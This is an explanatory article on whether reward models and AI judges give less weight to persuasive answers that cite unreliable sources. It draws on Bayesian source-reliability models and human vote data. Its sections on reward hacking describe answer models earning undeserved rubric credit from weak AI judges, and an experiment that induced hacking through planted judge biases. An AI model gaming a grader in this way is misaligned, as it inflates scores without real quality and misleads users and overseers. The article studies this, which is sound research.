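# Do reward models and AI judges discount persuasive evidence from unreliable sources?

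## What reward models and AI judges are, and what discounting a source means

Developers improve large language models partly by scoring their answers. People cannot read every answer that a training run produces, so other models do most of the scoring. Developers train a *reward model* on preference judgments to score any answer, then use its scores to train another model. An *AI judge* is a general language model given written instructions to score an answer or choose between answers. A *grader* is either of these, and the *answer model* is the model whose answers it grades.

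Suppose a user asks whether magnesium tablets prevent leg cramps at night. One answer says that they do little and cites a randomized trial with several thousand participants. Another says that they work well and cites an anonymous blog. The answers are equally long, fluent and confident. A grader that has to pick one ought to favor the answer that cites the trial, because the findings of a large trial depend far more closely on what magnesium does than an unnamed blogger's opinion does. *Source reliability* is how closely a source's claims depend on the truth. *Discounting* means giving a claim less weight because its source is less reliable, with the content held the same. Discounting a blogger's claim doesn't mean concluding the opposite, because bloggers are sometimes right. The proper size of the discount depends on how often each source is right.

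### How a grader arrives at a score

The training data for a reward model are pairs of answers to the same question, with a mark on the one that somebody preferred. Developers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the answer into a single number, r. They then adjust the whole until preferred answers tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons:

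P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the choice people made. Ranking a pair correctly by two points adds 0.13 to this loss, while ranking it wrongly by two points adds 2.13. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, points out that only differences in score matter. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged.

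The pairs do not record why an answer won. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) observe in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* that the reason is generally unknown, perhaps even to the people who chose. One voter may prefer the first magnesium answer because a large trial is good evidence, and another because a journal's name in brackets looks scholarly, but both votes produce the same training pair. A reward model can therefore reduce its loss by using any feature of the text that predicts the votes, even if it has nothing to do with evidence.

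An AI judge needs only a prompt, with no such training. The textbook reprints an influential prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. Its instructions are to compare two answers for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, ignore their order and length, explain the judgment briefly, and then name a winner or a tie. They include nothing about sources. Hou and colleagues included "appropriate use of citations" among the criteria in their prompt for scientific questions, but the prompt doesn't define it.

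Judges can also score one answer at a time. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes both formats. In the direct version, the judge gives each option a whole number from 0 to 5. This is fast, but a 3 can mean different things for different items. In the pairwise version, each option goes through about thirty comparisons. The judge sees every pair in both orders, and the researchers keep only the verdicts that are the same both times. They then fit a Bradley-Terry model to convert the wins and losses into scores.

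A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, with positive weights for things an answer should do and negative weights for things it should avoid. The judge returns yes or no for each. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) computes the reward by adding the weights of the good criteria that the answer meets to the weights of the bad ones that it avoids, then dividing by the total weight. Take an invented rubric for the magnesium question: 5 for describing the benefit correctly, 3 for citing a source, and −2 for recommending an unsafe dose. A correct and safe answer without a source earns (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. Citing either the anonymous blog or the large trial raises the score to 1.0, because the rubric has no criterion for the source's reliability.

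A grader's scores can affect the answer model's output in several ways. In best-of-N sampling, the answer model writes N answers, and the one the grader scores highest goes to the user or into a new set of training examples. In reinforcement learning, an optimizer changes the answer model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of reward models, found that accuracy on its questions predicted best-of-N performance well but was not sufficient for success in reinforcement learning. AI judges also supply preference pairs for other training, so a judge's error can pass into a reward model and then into the model trained on that reward model's scores.

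### Present, real, supporting, reliable

Many graders work from the text of the answer alone. The four AI judges that Hou and colleagues tested on scientific answers could not open any of the cited papers. Such a grader has to rely on *credibility cues*, which are visible signs that suggest reliability, such as a citation, a title, an outlet's name or technical language. A citation is the most common cue, and people often confuse four different facts about it.

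**A citation may be present or absent.** This is the only one of the four that a grader can always check by reading the answer. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) examined the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results, using 3,611 health questions. Of all statements in the summaries, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation.

A cited work may not exist. How often AI systems invent citations varies widely by system and field. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that models with access to real search results still fabricated 3 to 13% of the web addresses they cited. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) found that only 0.7% of 4,863 citations from biomedical research agents failed to lead to a real record.

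**Citation support** means that a cited work backs the claim it is cited for, which a real work may not do. Jeong estimates that 15.9% of the citations that resolved pointed to a paper that did not back the claim. That figure comes from an AI judge, and using a judge from another model family gave 10.6%. In one case, a model wrote that vaccine efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had stayed at about 91%, which was roughly correct, but cited a real ophthalmology article with no mention of vaccines. The problem was larger in Google's summaries, where Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements they could check, with a margin of about twelve points either way.

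**A source can support a claim and still be unreliable.** Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye disease called bixonimania and posted two reports about it on a preprint server in 2024. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, several chatbots soon described the condition as real, although at least one report contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up." While the preprints were online, an answer that cited one as evidence for the disease would have been citing a real document that supported its claim.

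Automatic checks tend not to assess the quality of a source, and this can be true even of graders that open the source and reward citation support. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on a citation rubric meant for use as a reward. The rubric checks whether the link works, whether the page is relevant and whether it supports the claim. In the paper's worked example, an answer calls the Taylor series a finite sum and cites an online calculus textbook. The link works and the page is relevant, but the textbook defines the series as an infinite sum, so the claim fails on support. The answer would have passed all three checks if it had cited an anonymous page that repeated the mistake.

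Graders can rate the sources themselves, but this also relies on cues. *SourceBench* (2026) offers a rubric that scores cited web pages from 1 to 5 on qualities such as accuracy and freshness, and it gives more weight to government, academic and scientific pages than to news. Publisher type is a reasonable but imperfect guide to reliability. Agnoli and colleagues scored cited health pages on whether they named their authors, gave dates, listed references and disclosed funding. Summaries that drew on pages with more of these marks scored very slightly lower on physicians' rubrics (a rank correlation of −0.05). Marks of a credentialed author or an institutional publisher, combined with advice to keep the doctor involved, went with slightly higher scores (0.10). Both relationships were close to zero, as was the one between citation support and accuracy, and summaries with no citations scored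 about as well as the rest. Measurement error may hide a modest link, since an AI judge applied the physicians' rubrics and a classifier checked support. Even so, a grader that took these cues as strong evidence of accuracy would have been wrong about this set of answers.

### Separating the source from the style

In the magnesium case, the source varies but the style stays the same. Real answers vary in both, and an answer with a weak source can be the better written one. *Persuasiveness* is how strongly a text moves a reader's judgment, whether or not its evidence is good. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) recounts that psychologists have treated the credibility of a source and the quality of an argument as separate factors in persuasion since the 1950s. Later theories hold that people rely more on cues such as apparent expertise when they have little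 time or motivation to think an argument through.

An experiment can separate the effect of a source's reliability from the effect of persuasive prose by varying each independently. The researcher writes four versions of an answer that makes the same claim, citing either a reliable or an unreliable source, in either plain or persuasive prose. Two more versions in plain prose serve as controls. One cites a famous source with a poor record, and the other cites no source. The table gives invented scores out of ten for four kinds of grader.

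| Grader | Reliable, plain | Reliable, persuasive | Unreliable, plain | Unreliable, persuasive | Famous name, poor record | No source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts by reliability | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Follows style | 5 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Follows prestige | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Distrusts every source | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The grader that follows style scores the persuasive blog answer (8) above the plain answer backed by the trial (5). Real graders are unlikely to follow style alone, and a small bonus for good prose may be fair, since clear writing helps the reader. The more informative measure is the score gap between answers citing reliable and unreliable sources. If that gap is three points in plain prose and one point in persuasive prose, persuasive writing has removed two-thirds of the discount.

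A grader that follows prestige is harder to detect. On the four main versions, it looks just like one that discounts properly, because famous sources are usually the reliable ones. A researcher can distinguish the two only with the version that cites a famous source with a poor record. A grader that distrusts every source can also seem to discount properly if the researcher tests only bad sources. It gives the trial and the blog the same 3. Because only differences count in the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores don't reward an answer model for finding better evidence, but they do reward it for dropping its citations, since the version without a source gets a 5.

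Two versions that differ in only one feature form a *matched pair*, and the change in judgment between them is the *cue influence* of that feature. Measuring it matters because a model can identify a cue correctly and still not use it. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 language models disputes between two sources with different track records, then swapped only the records. Qwen3.8-27B named the source with the better record 99.5% of the time, yet the swap did not shift its choices at all. GPT-6 Sol named the better source every time, and its choices reversed completely with the swap. These models were deciding what was true, not grading answers. The same was true in Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), *Whose Facts Win?*, which attached invented newspapers, agencies and social media users to equally plausible facts. The lesson about method still applies to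 graders, since asking one whether blogs are less reliable than trials does not reveal how it scores an answer that cites a blog.

### Why the error costs more in a grader

A grader that trusts a well-written but unreliable blog does more harm than a reader who makes the same mistake about leg cramps, because the grader's scores shape every answer the trained model later gives. Training reinforces whatever raises the score. If persuasive answers with poor sources earn an extra point, the model will produce more of them, including kinds that were too rare to appear in tests of the grader.

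*Reward hacking* occurs when training raises a grader's score but not the quality the score is meant to measure. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and defines hacking as growth in the bias term without growth in true quality.

Wang and colleagues deliberately induced reward hacking, using biases unrelated to sources. They added a bonus of 0.5 to an AI judge's score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing or self-praise, and trained a small model on the resulting scores. Hacking appeared in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start sooner when the feature already correlated with good answers early in training. A respectable-looking citation may well be a feature of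 that kind, though this experiment didn't test one.

Mahmoud and colleagues studied the mistakes AI judges ordinarily make, without planting any. Every 25 training steps, they took the rubric criteria that the answer model had just begun to get credit for and had three stronger models check whether the credit was deserved. In medical training with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the share of new credit that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65%. The model's score on a separate health benchmark peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. With a stronger judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%. The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes. Across all the runs, about a fifth of the undeserved credit went to answers that mentioned the right topic but didn't make the required claim.

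## How far a sound judge should discount an unreliable source

A grader can trust an unreliable source too much or too little. To tell which, a researcher has to know how much weight the source's report deserves. In probability theory, that weight is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability that the source would make the report if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would make the report if the claim were false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when evidence arrives, multiplies the odds on the claim by this ratio. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

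### From reliability to belief

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), gave philosophers a simple model of a source, and Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compared it with its main rival. In the model, the source is reliable with probability r, and a reliable source always reports the truth. An unreliable source ignores the truth and asserts the claim with probability a. It follows that:

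P(assertion | claim true) = r + (1 − r)a

P(assertion | claim false) = (1 − r)a

likelihood ratio = [r + (1 − r)a] / [(1 − r)a]

Real sources don't make mistakes at random, but Merdes and colleagues defend the model as a description of what the reader knows. A reader who has no idea how a blogger goes wrong can do little better than treat the blogger's mistakes as random.

In the magnesium tablets example, suppose the starting odds are even, a is 0.5, and r is 0.9 for the large trial and 0.1 for the anonymous blog. The trial's ratio is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, which raises the probability of whatever it reports from 0.50 to 0.95. The blog's ratio is 0.55 / 0.45 = 1.22, which raises it to 0.55. The two sources disagree, so if they are independent, the odds are 19 / 1.22, or about 15.5 to 1, in favor of the trial, a probability of 94%. A reward model whose scores reflected only the chance of being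 right would score the trial's answer about 2.7 points higher than the blog's on the Bradley-Terry scale.

The value of a also matters, because it describes what the source would assert regardless of the truth. The table shows how probable a claim that starts at 50% becomes once the source asserts it.

| Reliability r | Rarely asserts it without grounds (a = 0.1) | Even chance (a = 0.5) | Always asserts it (a = 1) |
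|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

A pure advocate, such as a salesman who would praise a car whatever its condition, has r = 0 and a = 1. His praise has a ratio of 1, so it should not change anyone's opinion of the car. An admission from a similar salesman can be strong evidence. With r = 0.1 and a = 0.95, praise for the car has a ratio of only 1.12, but a warning that the car is unsafe has a ratio of 3.2 in favor of the danger, because the salesman would seldom give that warning without good reason.

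In this model, the worst possible source is uninformative. The rival model, by the philosopher Erik Olsson, also allows for sources that are wrong more often than chance. If a reader expects a source to be right 30% of the time, its assertion lowers a 50% belief to 30%. Merdes and colleagues give a practical reason for leaving such sources out. If systematic liars are rare, a reader who watches for them will sometimes mistake an honest source for a liar and believe the opposite of the truth.

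### Strong evidence from a weak source

Many sources offer evidence as well as a bare assertion. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) shows that the strength of the evidence and the reliability of its source combine into a single likelihood ratio, and that reliability limits how large that ratio can be. An unreliable source therefore can't make up for its unreliability by describing stronger evidence. For example, a study whose result is 99% likely if a claim is true and 1% likely if it is false can raise the claim's probability from 0.50 to 0.99 for someone who sees the study firsthand. For someone who hears of it from a source with r = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the probability can rise only to 0.79, or to 0.80 if the source describes a study that settles the question.

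An answer that cites a trial can be wrong because the trial is wrong or because the answer misreports it. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes believing something because an authority asserts it from relying on someone to pass evidence on faithfully. A doctor may read a blood test correctly and still be wrong because the laboratory mixed up the samples. If there is a 0.8 chance that the answer reports the trial faithfully and a 0.9 chance that the trial is reliable, the chance of both is 0.72. With a = 0.5, the reader's confidence in the claim should then be 0.86, rather than the 0.95 that the trial itself would justify. A grader that cannot open a citation should therefore give it less weight than the cited work deserves.

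The same arithmetic applies to prose style. If 90% of correct answers and 90% of incorrect ones are fluent, fluency has a ratio of 1 and no value as evidence. If only 80% of incorrect answers were fluent, the ratio would be 1.125, enough to raise a belief of 0.5 to 0.53. Clumsy prose would then be stronger evidence, since its ratio of 0.5 would lower the same belief to 0.33. Fluency may have been a better guide when it took knowledge and effort to produce. A language model can write up a false claim about as well as a true one, so the two rates are close and fluency deserves almost no weight.

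Credibility cues lose their value in the same way. Citing a journal by name is evidence that an answer is correct only as long as correct answers do so more often than incorrect ones. Training a model with a grader that rewards journal names gradually removes that difference.

### Copies, repetitions and independent reports

When sources are independent, their ratios multiply. Two unrelated blogs, each with a ratio of 1.22, together give 1.49 and a probability of about 0.60. It would take fifteen such blogs to match the trial. This assumes that each blogger found something out separately, so that one blogger's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

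A second copy of a blog post adds no evidence to the first. Given the original, the copy would be just as likely to exist if the claim were false, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.55. An *evidence root* is the original observation or document from which one or more later reports derive, and a sound judge counts roots before counting reports. If an answer cites a trial, a press release about it and six news stories based on the press release, those eight documents share one root and together can't justify more confidence than the trial alone.

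A source that reports on the same question twice, with a fresh chance of error each time, falls between these cases. If r and a are both 0.5, one assertion raises the reader's belief from 0.50 to 0.75. A reader who considers two assertions together should reach 0.83. One who treats the second assertion as though it came from a new source will reach 0.90, which is too high because the truth of the claim and the reliability of the source are no longer independent after the first assertion. Each makes the other more likely. Merdes and colleagues consider the joint calculation correct, but they concede that real readers can hardly avoid updating one report at a time, because nobody knows in advance what a source will report next. If the source contradicts itself, the joint calculation is simple. A perfectly reliable source can't contradict itself, so this one must be unreliable, and belief returns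 to its starting value.

Agreement between independent sources can be strong evidence for an unlikely claim. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter of Bovens and Hartmann's book, discusses cases in which several witnesses to an unlikely event deserve more confidence than the same number of witnesses to a likely one. Suppose laboratories are looking for the gene behind a disease, and each has a 50% chance of being reliable and otherwise picks a candidate at random. With two candidates, one laboratory's report makes its choice 75% likely, and a second laboratory that agrees raises this to 90%. With a hundred candidates, one report makes its choice only about 50% likely, but a second that agrees raises this to 99%, because two random guesses would rarely land on the same gene. If the second laboratory copied the first, its agreement adds no support.

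### When a claim casts doubt on its source

So far r has been fixed. A reader usually has to estimate it, and what the source asserts is part of the evidence. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, if h is the probability of the claim beforehand, then after an assertion

new r = hr / [hr + (1 − r)a]

Trust in the source rises if h is above a, and falls if h is below it. Suppose a source with r = 0.9 asserts something the reader thought only 1% likely, again with a = 0.5. Belief in the claim rises from 0.01 to 0.16, while trust in the source falls from 0.90 to 0.15. Both changes are correct, because it is more likely that the source is unreliable than that a reliable source has reported a surprising truth.

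Collins and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. In one experiment, 131 people rated someone's reliability from 0 to 10, read a claim by that person, then rated the person again. Ratings rose by about 0.5 points after an expected claim, such as that drinking plenty helps a severe cough, and fell by about 1.1 after an unexpected one, such as that Valium is among the best remedies. A repetition with 79 people confirmed the rise but was inconclusive about the fall. In a further experiment, without any mention of reliability, 416 people rated a neutral claim from someone who had already made an expected or an unexpected one. An expected first claim raised the rating of the neutral claim by about 0.6 points.

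A mistaken reader can lose trust in a source because it is right. Someone sure of an outdated fact, for example, will lose trust in the journal that corrects it, and will then discount the journal's next correction too. Collins and colleagues suggest that this can drive groups with opposing views further apart. Merdes and colleagues conclude from simulations that neither of the two models explains how a reader who starts with only uncertain beliefs can work out whom to trust. A record of past claims checked against outcomes is a sounder basis for r, where one exists. A grader reading an unfamiliar blog seldom has such a record, and must rely on the claim's plausibility and the visible cues.

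### Evidence that somebody selected

A source that reports only facts can still mislead by choosing which ones to report. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) studied this in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, using a game called the Stick Contest. A judge has to decide whether the average length of five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, is more or less than 5 inches. Two contestants can see all five sticks, and each shows one to the judge. One contestant wins if the judge answers "longer" and the other wins if the judge answers "shorter". The judge knows which answer each contestant wants.

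Suppose the contestant who wants "longer" reveals a 6-inch stick, and all lengths were equally likely at the start. If the contestant picked the stick at random, the other four should average 5 inches. The expected average of the set is then 5.2, so the stick is slight evidence for "longer". If the contestant picked the longest stick, the other four lie between 1 and 6 inches and should average 3.5. The expected average is then 4.0, so the same stick is evidence for "shorter". On these assumptions, the contestant's longest stick helps only if it is longer than about 7.7 inches. Psychologists call this backfiring the *weak evidence effect*. It happens because a weak argument from someone who would have used a strong one suggests that no strong one exists.

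Barnett and colleagues had 723 people play both contestant and judge. As contestants, they were given sticks of 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches and predicted which one each side would show first. Two-thirds expected each side to start with its strongest. As judges, they saw a stick and marked their belief on a slider where 50 was neutral. Among those who expected the strongest evidence first, a barely favorable stick moved belief against the contestant who showed it, to 34.7. It had no effect on the others, who averaged 50.1. The difference fits the theory, but the researchers didn't assign people their expectations, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as attention. The researchers' formal model of such reasoning also predicted the judgments better than models without it, though its advantage was small relative to the margin of error.

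The discount for selection can be large. Suppose that a study of useless tablets has a 5% chance of a favorable result and a study of effective ones has an 80% chance. A favorable result from one study chosen in advance has a likelihood ratio of 16 and raises a belief of 0.5 to 0.94. If an advocate instead searches twenty studies for a favorable one to cite, they are almost certain to find one if the tablets work, but they also have a 64% chance if the tablets don't. The ratio is then 1.56, and the belief rises only to 0.61. In both cases the citation is genuine, the study supports the claim and the research was honest. A grader that checked only those things, and not how the answer model found the study, would give the advocate's citation far too much weight.

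What a source leaves out can matter just as much. Hahn and colleagues describe a reference letter that praises a university applicant only for being punctual and polite. Readers lower their opinion of the applicant if the writer was in a position to know about better qualities, but otherwise the omission means little. Similarly, if an answer model cites only a blog in support of magnesium tablets, that may count against the tablets, provided the model had searched for the best support it could find.

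### How people weigh sources

People pay attention to who is speaking. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that humans have mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation, and that people would not benefit from communication without them. They compare this vigilance to that of pedestrians on a crowded street, who walk without fear but still watch one another a little. A good informant has to be both competent (knowing the truth) and benevolent (wanting to share it). Either can depend on the occasion, as in their example of Joan, who is a good guide to Japanese prints except when she is selling one.

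People often rely on general impressions instead. Sperber and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants judged the trustworthiness of strangers from photographs. Judgments made after a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with those made with no time limit. But children as young as three already take an informant's past accuracy into account.

Zhang and colleagues cite the classic experiment on persuasion, by Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss (1951), as evidence that comparable content has more influence when it comes from a more credible source. Hovland and Weiss also found that this advantage had largely disappeared after about a month. Their finding drew attention to the *sleeper effect*, in which a message that people at first discounted gains influence over time. The usual explanation is that people remember the claim but no longer connect it with its source. Later studies did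 not always find the effect. A meta-analysis by Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín (2004) found the effect when both the message and the reason to distrust it had made a strong first impression. The effect was larger when people learned of that reason only after reading the message.

Hahn and colleagues asked whether people combine source and content roughly as Bayes' rule requires. In their first experiment, 97 school students read short dialogues in which somebody argued, for instance, that a drug was safe because studies had found no side effects. The speaker cited either one study or fifty, and had read about them in either the journal *Science* or a circular email. Ratings were higher for fifty studies and for *Science*, and the two together raised ratings by more than the sum of their separate effects, as one would expect if good evidence counts for more when it comes from a good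 source.

The second experiment is less reassuring. The researchers gave 120 undergraduates one of three advertisements for an energy drink, from either a consumer watchdog or a spam email. One advertisement was full of statistics, one relied on testimonials and one had almost no content. For the testimonials, the watchdog changed beliefs more than the email did. For the statistics, there was no significant difference between the two sources. Hahn and colleagues consider this compatible with their theory, and with twenty people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real difference. But readers had no support for the email's statistics beyond the email itself, so the ceiling on how much a weak source can change beliefs should have applied there too. The impressive content may have kept readers from discounting the source.

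People can also discount too much. When Collins and colleagues attributed claims to unreliable speakers, such as a drug addict giving medical advice, belief in the claims fell by 0.7 points out of 10 in one sample and by 1.7 in another. A drop is justified only if such speakers are wrong more often than chance, and nothing in the brief descriptions established that they were. A grader that learned from human judgments could learn to discount too little or too much.

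Language models used as readers vary even more, as Zhang and colleagues found when they swapped two sources' track records. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, science questions along with evidence for the correct answer. Attributing the evidence to an authority instead of an anonymous post or private individual raised the models' stated confidence but did not always make their answers more accurate. The models only answered questions in this test and did no grading.

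### Is a good argument good whoever makes it?

One could object that a grader should look only at the reasoning in an answer and ignore where it came from. Traditional textbooks on reasoning list the appeal to authority and the attack on the speaker's character as fallacies, on the grounds that an argument should be judged on its own merits.

A sound judge should not discount some arguments at all, even when the source is unreliable. Sperber and colleagues note that a logical proof is believable even from an untrustworthy source, because the reader accepts the conclusion based on the premises and the steps. A grader would be wrong to mark down a valid proof that there are infinitely many primes because an anonymous blogger posted it. Collins and colleagues extend the point to arguments from evidence when the reader can check all the relevant facts.

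Most arguments about the world include something the reader can't check. Suppose an answer reports that 30 of 100 people on magnesium had cramps, compared with 50 of 100 on a placebo, and concludes that the tablets prevented about 20 cases per hundred. A grader can check the subtraction without knowing anything about the source, but can't confirm from the text that anyone counted the cramps. It has to take the counts on trust however careful the reasoning is, so r applies to them in full, and the conclusion is no more reliable than they are.

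Even if every stated fact is accurate, the source also matters because the author chose which facts to include. Omitted facts can undermine a conclusion drawn from evidence, though not one established by proof. One favorable study may be true and relevant but outweighed by nineteen that the author left out. The reader therefore has to consider whether the author would have mentioned contrary studies.

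Even for proofs, the objection holds only if the reader never misses a mistake. A grader might catch 70% of flawed proofs and never reject a sound one. If 10% of one author's proofs are flawed and 50% of another's are, a proof in which this grader finds no flaw is 97% likely to be sound if it came from the first author and 77% likely if it came from the second. If the grader caught every flaw, both figures would be 100% and the author's record would not matter.

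## What human votes and released models show about citations

If voters favor answers with citations and seldom check them, a reward model trained on their votes may learn to favor citations too. Two public websites have collected thousands of votes on answers that cite sources, and voters on one site behaved differently from voters on the other.

### Votes from the public

On Search Arena, a visitor asks a question, two unnamed models with web access answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) released 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from seven weeks in the spring of 2025. The 11,650 users came from 136 countries, and only about a fifth of their questions asked for a simple fact. Their votes show which answers they preferred, which may not be the more accurate ones. Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons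 and, excluding ties, agreed with the user 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

To find out which features went with winning, the researchers extended the Bradley-Terry formula. They followed LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which had used the same method to separate style from substance on Chatbot Arena, a similar site for general questions:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(s(A) − s(B) + γz)

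Here, s is the overall strength of the model that wrote each answer, z is the difference between the two answers in some feature, and γ is the weight that best fits the votes. If γ is positive, the answer with more of the feature tends to win, after allowing for the models' strength. On Search Arena, γ was 0.209 for the number of citations and 0.334 for length. Citations mattered most on questions that called for analysis and had no significant effect on requests for instructions or troubleshooting.

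Voters who prefer answers with more citations could be showing good judgment, since those answers may be better researched. Miroyan and colleagues therefore examined citation support in about 800 conversations. An AI model split each answer into claims, compared each claim with the page it cited, and labeled the page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The weight was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect, so the study gives no clear evidence that voters penalized them.

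A one-unit advantage in supporting citations raises an even chance of winning to 57.2%, and the same advantage in irrelevant citations raises it to 56.7%. The unit is a relative difference, not one extra citation. LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers' citation counts by their sum, so six citations against four gives 0.2, as does twelve against eight. It then normalizes the result without defining that step, which most likely means dividing by the standard deviation. If the unit is a standard deviation, a one-unit gap between two answers is fairly ordinary. If it is the plain ratio, one unit is the largest gap possible, between an answer that has such citations and one that has none.

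Some of the "irrelevant" citations that the researchers examined linked to pages on neighboring topics, and others were attached to claims that went slightly beyond what the page stated. A voter who skimmed such a page could have believed that it supported the answer. Voters would have had to read carefully to tell these citations from supporting ones, and the votes give little sign that many did.

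The type of source made a smaller difference. With the number of citations held constant, the weights were 0.073 for technology sites such as Stack Overflow, 0.061 for blogs and community sites such as Substack, 0.057 for social media and −0.071 for Wikipedia. Favoring blogs over an encyclopedia may be sensible for some questions, even though it looks like the opposite of discounting unreliable sources. In the rejected answers the researchers read, the Wikipedia article was often too broad for the question or too old for a question about current events. One user who asked about sports news preferred an answer that cited a news outlet's sports pages to one based on Wikipedia.

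The evidence on types of source is also fragile. Arena, which runs the site, had analyzed roughly the first 7,000 votes. Links to YouTube and community sites seemed to help an answer win, but when the analysts put length, number of citations and type of source into one regression, only length and number of citations remained significant. In a small experiment from the same analysis, the site showed some answers with citations in the provider's own format and others in a standard format. The standard format had a slight advantage (a weight of 0.044), and the models' rankings hardly changed. Voters seem to have cared much more about how many citations an answer had than about how they looked.

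### Votes from researchers

SciArena is a similar site for questions about scientific literature, and Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe more than 20,000 votes from it. The first phase involved 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training in how to vote. For every question, a search system gave both models the same 30 passages from scientific papers, and a further step removed bold type, bullet points and other formatting from the answers. A second expert judged a sample of 400 comparisons and agreed with the first on 82% of them.

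Zhao and colleagues fitted the same kind of regression. For citation support, they used 3,000 of the votes and had an AI model label the citations.

| Feature | Weight on Search Arena | Weight on SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154, together with contradicting ones |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | Counted with irrelevant ones |
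| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

Researchers gave a good deal of credit for the accuracy of citations but little for their number. One more unit of supporting citations raised a 50% chance of winning to 53.9%, and one more unit of irrelevant or contradicting citations lowered it to 46.2%. The contrast with Search Arena may come partly from the labels, because irrelevant and contradicting citations were grouped together and the contradicting ones could account for much of the negative weight. The sites also differed in their questions, formatting and voter training, so expertise may not fully explain the contrast.

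SciArena's votes still provide little evidence about source reliability, because every citation came from a database of scholarly papers and voters rarely had to choose between a trial and a blog. Four researchers who compared the site with commercial tools said the tools sometimes cited blogs and media articles, which the researchers trusted less. But the votes can't show whether people act on that opinion when a blog supports an attractive answer.

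AI judges don't reproduce these votes well. Zhao and colleagues gave a range of models 2,000 pairs of answers on which a researcher had expressed a clear preference, and asked each model to pick the better answer. OpenAI's o3 did best, agreeing with the researcher's choice 65.1% of the time, and Meta's Llama 4 models did worst, at less than 58%. All of these judges date from 2025, and later models may do better. But we can't tell from overall agreement whether a judge weighs citations as people do.

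### People and AI judges on the same answers

Hou and colleagues made that comparison on 12,249 pairs of answers from SciArena, using the researchers' votes and the verdicts of four AI judges. They used mixed-effects models, which are regressions that estimate the average effect of a feature while allowing it to vary between groups. The groups included subjects, types of question and pairs of answer models. The regressions controlled for the length of each answer and for how much of its content the other answer lacked.

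They separated the number of citations from their diversity. Diversity is the entropy of the citations, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share that goes to source i. Four citations to four different papers have a diversity of 2. If three go to the same paper, it is 0.81, and if all four do, it is 0. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changed when its lead over the other answer in a given feature grew by one standard deviation.

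| Who judged | More diverse citations | More citations |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | Not significant |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | Not significant |
| Skywork Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 |

The researchers' dislike of extra citations seems to contradict the small positive weight that Zhao and colleagues found on the same site. The results probably differ because Hou and colleagues held diversity constant. Citing a new paper raises both the count and the diversity, while repeating a citation raises only the count. The negative figure therefore probably reflects mostly a dislike of answers that cite the same few papers repeatedly.

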